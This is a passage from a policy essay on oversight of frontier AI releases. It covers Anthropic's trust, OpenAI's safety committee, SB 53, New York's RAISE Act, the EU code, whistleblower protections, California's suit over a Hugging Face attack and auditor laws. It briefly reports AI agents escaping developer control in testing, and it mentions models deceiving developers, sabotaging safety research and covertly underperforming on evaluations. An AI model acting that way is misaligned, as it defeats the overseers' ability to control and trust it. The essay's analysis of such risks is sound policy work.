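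The trustees can't stop a release. They also can't dismiss the chief executive, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the company's 2026 prospectus. They influence releases indirectly, through the directors they choose. Anthropic's theory is that these directors will make sure executives check models for catastrophic risks and don't just try to be first to market. This might work well over several years, but it's a slow way to deal with a dangerous model due out next week. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, and none of its known powers would let it veto such a change.

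The trust's hold on the board also became less secure in 2026. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. But by early October one of the trust's four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter then in force, notes that Anthropic's chief executive could break ties. With three directors on each side, Dario Amodei could have had the deciding vote.

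The listing in November brought in another set of rules. The Tech Portal counts four of the seven directors as the trust's choices, but the fuller account in Boston 25 News shows that the fourth depends on others:

- The trust elects three directors by itself.
- The other stockholders elect three, and the seven co-founders have 50.1% of those votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that person.

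The founders were expected to control the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee's members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. So if the founders object, the trust can't fill a majority of the board with people it chooses. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees might not be able to remove a majority of the board either.

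The founders' voting power protects Anthropic from ordinary investors who want faster releases. Anthropic also warned those investors in its prospectus that decisions made for the mission could reduce the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That will make it harder for them to complain later that the company misled them. But the new rules protect Anthropic's mission mostly as its founders understand it. A release review is supposed to be a check on the executives, and the founders include the chief executive and the president.

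Stockholders may also be able to overrule the trust. Morley and colleagues explain that a large enough supermajority can change its powers without the trustees' consent, which they call a "failsafe". The required majority rises over time, but outsiders don't know how large it is because the trust agreement isn't public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, argues that Anthropic hasn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. If the founders' votes count towards the supermajority, other investors probably can't reach it without them, so the trust would be better protected from those investors but more dependent on the founders.

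The right to sue under the 2023 design doesn't help the public much. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Morley and colleagues present this as a way to keep the trustees accountable, but it doesn't let outsiders force the trustees to act against the company.

Anthropic could give the trust's appointees more direct influence without changing who controls the company. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of two trust appointees, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. If the committee had a power like that of OpenAI's committee, they could stop a particular model without trying to replace anyone.

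### How to design a review board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is a more general guide to such bodies. It uses "ethics board" to mean a group that promotes ethical behaviour at a company, which could include reviewing its releases. The paper identifies five choices in designing one.

| Choice | Main options and their effects |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | The board could oversee releases, advise directors, help assess risks, review risk management, interpret the company's principles or hear from whistleblowers |
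| Legal structure | A separate body can bind the company by contract and is more independent; an internal one gets information more easily, but management can disband it |
| Members | A board that picks its own new members is more independent; removing a member should take a special majority and a special reason |
| Decisions | Binding decisions are probably more effective, but many companies would oppose them |
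| Resources | Direct company funding gives the company leverage; information from managers may be biased, so the board needs several sources |

OpenAI's committee is part of the OpenAI group but belongs to a different legal entity from the business, an unusual arrangement that allows a contract between the two to make the committee's decisions binding. Schuett and colleagues point out that even a binding contract can't physically force a company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence of breaking it is liability. The attorneys general put some extra pressure on OpenAI.

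They also argue that nobody should be able to remove a member because of the substance of a decision. Neither OpenAI's conditions nor the published terms of Anthropic's trust include that protection. Adding it would be one of the most useful changes to either, because a member who might lose their seat for blocking a release has a strong reason not to block it.

Voting rules can matter just as much. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may fail to reach decisions if it needs too large a majority or too many members present. If the company can release a model unless the board objects, a deadlocked board cannot stop the release. A duty to deliberate should therefore require the board's approval, at least for the most dangerous models, so that deadlock prevents release.

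The record of ethics boards is discouraging. In 2019 Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. In 2022 nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting them. Schuett and colleagues found only one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content moderation, not product launches. They see an ethics board as an extra layer of defence and think most of its value depends on its members.

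### The crisis of November 2023

The best-known objection to relying on directors comes from OpenAI's history. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and offered them jobs. The dismissal also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

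The directors' authority lasted only as long as staff and investors accepted it. A charter can't stop researchers from resigning or make investors put in more money. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap soon afterwards that something similar could happen at the company. Anthropic's listing may have raised the stakes for its employees, who now have a share price to watch when directors consider delaying a model. The Tech Portal reports that employees who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

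The crisis offers only limited evidence of how a safety review would work, however. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI's new board and concluded in 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. The old board also never gave employees a detailed explanation, so they had little reason to take its side.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and has accused him of giving it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she's right, the directors could fire the chief executive but had no reliable way to take part in a release decision. A duty to review each release would have involved them much earlier, when they could have asked for a smaller change than his removal.

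A power over single releases might also survive pressure better than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Delaying a model for a month leaves the leadership in place and doesn't force employees to take sides. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Altman kept his job and his staff. The committee can name the test the model failed and say what would change its mind. A delay costs investors some revenue, but most can accept that.

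That example is limited evidence, because OpenAI's leaders defended the decision as their own. A committee that stopped a flagship model against their wishes would meet far more resistance, especially if a competitor had just released something similar. The narrower power would probably last through a short delay based on clear test results, but it's much less likely to last through an indefinite halt, or several halts in a row, unless the members are hard to remove. If OpenAI's nonprofit board wanted to take away the committee's power after an unpopular halt, it would at least have to notify California's attorney general first.

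## The case for a legal duty to follow a published safety process

A board's willingness to stop a model depends on who appoints its members, but a statute can put the same duty on every large developer, whoever owns it. Laws passed in California and New York require large developers to write down how they manage severe risks, publish the document and follow it. The developers still choose what goes into the process and decide whether to release a model.

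Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". It comes from a 2025 report by academics whom California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice after he vetoed a stricter bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the approach and explains how to implement California's law.

### Why lawmakers might start with the companies' own rules

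The argument starts from a dilemma. Serious harm may come before lawmakers understand the risks of AI well, but if they act sooner, they may write poor rules that are hard to repeal.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think a law can ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose what they did and found. Officials check these claims, and legislators use the results to write better rules later.

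SB 53, the California law, requires the state's Department of Technology to report every year from 1 January 2027 on whether terms such as "frontier model" still fit the technology. If lawmakers aren't confident that 10^26 training operations will be the right threshold for a frontier model in two years, they have even less reason to be confident about a passing score on a safety test.

The approach also makes a broken promise easier to punish than consumer law does. Under SB 53, California only has to show that a large developer didn't comply with its own framework, not that the promise misled customers. The developer can't avoid penalties by promising nothing, because the law requires it to publish a framework that covers ten listed topics.

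Another reason to start with this duty is that legislators seem more likely to pass it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. A weak duty may therefore achieve more than a strong one that fails to pass, at least if legislators revisit it.

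The case is much stronger on why companies should be trusted than on how to verify what they say. SB 53 gives officials summaries and incident reports, but it doesn't give them access to the models or a right to inspect a company's internal record of a release. Most of the evidence comes from companies that want to sell the models. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California will need to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the guide's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which is relevant because the argument is that companies deserve some trust.

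### What the American and European texts require

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that train models above the 10^26 threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

The EU regulates the same companies through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and safety. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Independent experts drafted the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter sets out how a developer can show that it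 complies. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Publish a report summarising risk assessments and their results, at the latest on the day of release; follow the company's own framework | Publish a similar report before deployment; follow the company's own framework | Decide whether the risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are; send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office |
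| Who is responsible inside the company | The company decides | The company decides | A board or similar body oversees the risks, senior managers own them, and other staff monitor and check the work |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | Not required | Not required | Required in detail |
| Who receives the documents | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services also gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services also gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The AI Office; the public gets a summary in some cases |
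| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to "comply with" their own published frameworks, so a developer that breaks its framework violates the law even if nobody comes to harm.

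One of the ten topics in the framework is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. This is the closest the law comes to requiring deliberation, but the developer only has to describe its approach. It could write that the chief executive reads a summary of the tests before each launch, and it would comply with that part of its framework as long as the chief executive did so, even if nobody argued against the release.

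The report that SB 53 requires with each model doesn't fill the gap. It must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and a system card can serve as the report. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra probably meets the requirement, though it has only one sentence on who approved the launch.

Oddly, the law requires reasons for decisions less important than releasing a model. A company must publish a justification when it makes a material change to its framework. If it removes sensitive passages from a published document, it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The legislature could have required a justification for each release in similar language.

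SB 53 also limits its penalties to large developers. A developer that trains a frontier model but has revenue below $500 million must publish a basic report on it. But a well-funded start-up with a very capable model and no product could ignore this duty without facing a fine under the Act.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90% and brought most of the text into line with California's law.

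The final law still goes further than SB 53 in a few ways. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Privately held developers must also tell the state who owns 5% or more of the company.

New York also differs in that its new office can write regulations, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office might require a written account of each release decision, with the main objections and the company's answers. It could try this without a new statute, though a developer could challenge the rule as going beyond what the legislature authorised. The rule could also have effects outside New York. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard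 wherever their customers are.

### The European code

The EU code requires the developer to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The developer first sets criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin in case its tests miss something. It then identifies ways the model could cause severe harm, including attacks with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. After testing the model and its safeguards, it compares the remaining risk with the criteria. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer has to reduce it or withhold the model.

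The Model Report has to explain the outcome. It must contain:

- a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company made the decision, including whether anyone outside it contributed.

A developer normally sends the report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it can take up to 15 more working days, but it must immediately send an interim report that includes these reasons.

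The code requires developers to explain much more than OpenAI published about Astra. A developer that doubts it could catch a model covertly underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities has to explain why the risk is still acceptable and what finding would change its mind. Officials would see the explanation, but the public probably wouldn't.

The code still doesn't require the company to record who disagreed, or to let anyone argue the other side before the decision. So a manager could decide to launch in a ten-minute meeting and ask a colleague to write an impressive justification afterwards. The duty to state when the justification would fail makes this somewhat harder, because the writer has to think about how the company could be wrong.

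### Which of them requires deliberation

The EU code comes close to a deliberation requirement. It assigns responsibility to identifiable parts of the company, and it requires the developer to record its reasoning and to stop if it finds the risk unacceptable. The Commission can't veto a launch, but under the AI Act it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. Breaking the code isn't automatically illegal, because the fines apply to breaches of the Act. In practice, a signatory that abandoned the code would have to show that it met the Act's requirements some other way.

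SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to document their safety practices and act consistently with what they wrote. The laws don't specify who must deliberate, whether anyone needs to hear objections, or who can stop a release, but they can enforce a deliberative process that a company has already adopted. For example, if OpenAI's promise to document its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning is part of the framework the law covers, failing to keep that record would be a violation punishable by a fine.

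Even that depends on which document the duty covers. A company with a separate framework for legal purposes, as OpenAI has, could promise little in it and put its more ambitious promises in another document. SB 53 partly addresses this by also prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. But that prohibition doesn't apply to statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a promise wasn't necessarily false or misleading just because the company later abandoned it.

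### Employees as a check on sham reviews

An outsider usually can't tell from a well-written report whether anyone took the review seriously. But the people who attended the meeting know whether the decision came before the evidence and whether a manager told them to soften a finding. SB 53 is meant to make it safer for them to tell someone.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. Breaking the published framework is a violation, so an employee who sees colleagues skip a promised review can report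 it without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

A developer can't use a contract to prevent these disclosures or punish an employee for making them. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that employees can sue over retaliation themselves, whereas only the attorney general can seek the law's other penalties. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order temporary relief quickly, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

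Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who files a report every month on the investigation. At least every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Executives who dismissed a warning, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the Hugging Face attack, couldn't keep it from the directors. The warning might still reach the directors too late, because a company can review and launch a model well within three months.

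The protection is also limited to safety staff, and it does not cover employees who go to the press. An engineer on a product team who overhears that a review was a formality would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's law has no equivalent section. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and signatories to the code promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities.

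The largest limit on whistleblower protection under SB 53 is that the law leaves specific procedural duties to the company's own framework. If a company has promised that its safety group will answer every written objection before a launch, an employee can point to an objection that nobody answered. But if it has promised only to "consider relevant evidence", a ten-minute meeting might count, and there may be no violation to report. Whistleblower protection works best alongside specific procedural duties.

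### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore the law.

According to Fortune (2026), the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report published with the model, which stated that the extra safeguards were needed only when a model had both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy.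 The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company wrote the rule, applied it to a model it wanted to sell, and explained what the rule meant in a document released with the model. If the explanation changed the rule, it might count as a material modification under SB 53, and OpenAI would have to publish a justification within 30 days. If it only clarified the rule, OpenAI has to show that the older text allows that reading.

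A developer that misreads its own safety framework in good faith could still violate SB 53. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework, although the size of the fine depends on how severe the violation was. Developers therefore have good reason to write clear rules and to settle doubtful cases in writing before a launch.

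The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but did not say it would act in this case. Its main action against OpenAI came nine months later and concerned the attack on Hugging Face.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in September 2026. The California Attorney General's Office wrote in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

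He sued under two older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking court orders to end the practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations.

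There are good legal reasons to prefer these laws to SB 53. SB 53 allows the attorney general to seek fines but doesn't expressly provide for court orders that make a company change how it works or give up profits. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, none of which the Hugging Face attack caused. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if catastrophic risk materially increases. Lawyers could argue at length over whether July's events meet these conditions.

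The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. SB 53 makes it a violation for a developer to break its own policy if that policy is in its published framework. But the alleged failures happened during development and testing, so even an excellent review on release day could have missed them.

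The dispute over information is more worrying for "trust but verify". According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state alleges that the company refused to give details about the rest and answered subpoenas largely with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If that's true, California couldn't get full information about a company's incidents even with a subpoena, which is a stronger tool than anything in SB 53's reporting system.

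OpenAI disputes this account. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general, published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He adds that the state has singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared.

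Campaign groups have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law, since only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. In November Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from systems they don't understand. A private plaintiff under this law must show that it lost money or property, which will be a serious obstacle for groups worried mainly about future catastrophes. The suit also rejects the premise of SB 53, since making companies follow their own plans does little good if they can't control their models at all.

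The European Commission has stronger tools for checking a company's claims. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and impose fines. A company that ignores a demand, or gives an incorrect or misleading answer, can be fined as much as one that breaches the Act's main duties. Officials can therefore ask for the evidence behind a Model Report without first proving that the model is dangerous, though they will need enough expert staff to understand the answers.

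### Whether a company can write itself an easy process

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 sets a very low bar. He told Fortune that a company must adopt a voluntary safety plan of its choice and "communicate honestly about it". The company can change the plan over time, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

Defenders reply that a company can't leave out awkward subjects, because its framework has to cover all ten topics, including outside assessment and the risks of internal use. The company also has to publish the framework, so journalists, investors and rival companies can see whose plan is weakest. It has to review the framework every year and describe how it uses national, international and industry standards. Defenders argue that as those standards improve, an unusually weak process will become harder to justify.

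These replies do little about a company that wants to be vague, though they work against one that wants to say nothing. SB 53 rewards vague promises for the same reason that consumer law does, and it may push careful companies to cut the most useful details from their frameworks. Illinois also requires companies to hire outside auditors, but an auditor who checks whether a company followed a vague plan will find little.

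SB 53 also gives a company 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and explain it. On a plain reading, a developer could weaken a rule on Monday, release a model under the weaker rule on Tuesday and publish its reasons nearly a month later. If Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause had been part of a framework covered by SB 53, the company would have had to explain the change publicly but wouldn't have needed anyone's consent.

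Lawmakers could fix much of this without telling companies which risks to accept. They could require each framework to name the body that reviews a release, and require that body to answer written objections. If a company weakened its framework, the law could apply the new version only to models released at least 30 days after its publication. A company could still conclude that its model is safe, and regulators wouldn't need to know the right safety threshold.

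The EU's AI Act provides a further protection by requiring developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their own frameworks contain. The Commission can therefore argue that a process was inadequate even if the company followed it perfectly, which makes it riskier for a company to adopt an easy process. But officials would have to make the kind of judgement that supporters of "trust but verify" doubt they can make yet.

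### Whether American courts would treat it as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, and companies can invoke it too. SB 53 requires developers to publish a good deal about their models, and a law requiring them to explain each release would go further.

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter about laws that make companies express opinions. A model's release date, its supported languages and a test result such as "it solved 86 of 226 challenges" are all facts. But a deliberation requirement is mainly about judgements, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

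Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show the danger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* the court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* it blocked a rule that resembles a pre-release review. Before launching an online service that children were likely to use, companies had to write a report on how it might harm children and make a plan to reduce the risks. The court thought the rule probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports went to the state only on request.

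A developer challenging SB 53 would rely heavily on *NetChoice*, but California has a good answer. The children's rule was a problem because it made companies judge whether lawful content was harmful to children, so the state was using them to discourage speech it disliked. The court suggested that a duty to assess and report other kinds of risk might not raise the same problem. The chance that a model will break into a hospital's computers has little to do with anyone's opinions. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, which keeps it further from regulating ideas.

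A company could still argue that limits on what a chatbot tells users about biology are limits on speech, because chatbots produce text. Some developers would probably be willing to make that argument. Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025, partly on First Amendment grounds, over another AI disclosure law, which covers training data. OpenAI and Anthropic are less likely to sue, since both have asked for binding rules.

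A legislature could reduce the risk by regulating what companies do more than what they publish. It could require a named group to meet, hear the case against release and keep a record, much as employers must investigate accidents and keep files on them. An attorney general could obtain the record during an investigation. After *NetChoice*, even a confidential record may count as compelled speech, but a duty to hold the review would be easier to defend than a duty to publish a statement of belief. If a court struck down SB 53's publication rules, the law would keep its other parts in force wherever they can work alone. The whistleblower protections almost certainly can, and the duty to comply with a framework might, though only the company and its employees would know what the framework contained.

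## The case for mandatory outside reviewers

Under the California and New York laws, a developer still tests its own model, interprets its own rules and decides for itself whether the model is safe. Supporters of mandatory outside review think a company can't be the only judge of its own safety, so people it doesn't control must take part in the review or check it. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," says Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

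The main reason to require outside reviewers is that the company wants to conclude that its model is safe to deploy. It has spent a great deal on the model and loses revenue every week it waits. This can bias even honest reviewers inside the company, because the evidence about a new model is often ambiguous, and people tend to read ambiguous evidence as supporting the conclusion they hope for. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI may have read its framework correctly, but its reading was also the one that allowed it to sell the model.

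An outside reviewer is useful even when the company is being careful. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra were less alarming than OpenAI's own, and OpenAI's leaders needed to explain the difference. Outsiders may also be better at making the case against a release because, unlike employees, they don't have to work with a disappointed product team after arguing for a long delay.

Outside reviewers start out knowing less about the model than the company's staff, but the company can show them its evidence. Security is a more serious objection. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model or a list of its weaknesses could leak it, so a law on outside review needs rules on confidentiality as well as access.

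### What is law and what is only proposed

Illinois and California had both legislated on outside reviewers by the end of September 2026, but only Illinois requires developers to hire one.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does | Must a developer use an outside reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start on 1 January 2028 | Makes large developers have an independent party audit their compliance every year | Yes |
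| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register by 1 January 2029 | Sets up a registry of AI auditors, with rules on independence and on what their reports contain | No |
| California SB 813 | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations" | No |
| California's November recommendations | Proposals that need legislation | State-set standards, outside verification at every stage and a power to shut down models in an emergency | Yes |

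SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. It resembles California's SB 53 and uses the same thresholds for large developers, but it also requires an annual audit, which Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes as the first of its kind in the country. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

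The audit could make it much harder for a company to fake its internal deliberation. As under SB 53, a developer must describe in its framework how it reviews a model before deployment, and the auditor can ask for evidence that the review took place. If the developer promises in the framework to keep a written record of objections, the auditor can ask to read it.

But an audit of compliance can't make up for a framework that commits the company to little. The audit is also annual, so a company could release several models before an auditor looked at any of them, and the law doesn't give the auditor a vote on whether to release the next one.

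It is unclear how much of the audit Illinois officials will see. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that they receive the full audit and the public gets a redacted summary, but Hunton's account suggests that officials get the redacted summary too. This matters because the most useful findings, such as a known way to defeat a safeguard, are the most likely to be redacted.

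In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups, objected to the audits as an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak against SB 315 as written, because the audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that grew past that threshold would have to comply, but it could afford a lawyer by then.

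TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, had a better objection. Its representative complained in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that the state would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. That answers only half of the objection, because even a very capable auditor needs a standard to measure the company against.

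### California's auditors

California has regulated auditors but has not yet required companies to hire them. From 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone not registered with the state from carrying out "covered" audits, which examine the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency in charge to open the registry in 2027.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the independence rules for auditors. Auditors can't take on an audit if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't evaluate their own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. The last rule covers people who have just left the company, but an auditor who hopes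 to join it next year has a similar conflict of interest.

The audit report is useful for a deliberation requirement because the auditor must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, describe the limits of the audit and propose remedies for any failings. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could later find out what a company knew when it released a model.

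SB 813 adds a tier of more expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. To become one, an auditor has to convince the state that it can assess the risks of AI systems and explain its methods. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly doesn't require any developer to engage one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary.

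A developer might still hire a verification organisation because an audit could help it in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives a company some reason to get audited, but also a reason to look for an auditor who is easy to please. Verification organisations must report to the state every year on their own methods, funding and governance, but the bill doesn't make them hand over what they found at any particular company.

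The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency to align its rules with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept work a company has already done for a similar requirement if that work meets California's requirement. OpenAI supported both bills.

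### The November recommendations

On 18 November California published recommendations that would make this voluntary system compulsory. State officials wrote them in consultation with four outside experts whom Governor Newsom had convened in September. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and outsiders would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

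The verification organisations would need a licence, which the state could revoke. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that they would turn the state's standards into tests, get enough access to the models to run those tests, and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would fix the biggest weakness of the current laws, because reviewers would no longer check a company against its own promises and officials would see the results.

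The report also proposes letting officials order a company to stop a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

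That power is for emergencies, so it probably wouldn't apply if a reviewer thought a company had released a model on weak evidence but nobody could point to an imminent disaster. Officials or verifiers could stop such a release only if the legislature let them block models that failed the state's standards.

None of this is binding yet. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) quotes legislative expert Chris Micheli, who expects lawmakers to take up AI in January at the earliest. Xavier Becerra,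 who will be governor by then, has promised to work quickly for "independent verification" and "real shutdown authority", so the proposals have a reasonable chance of surviving Newsom's departure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

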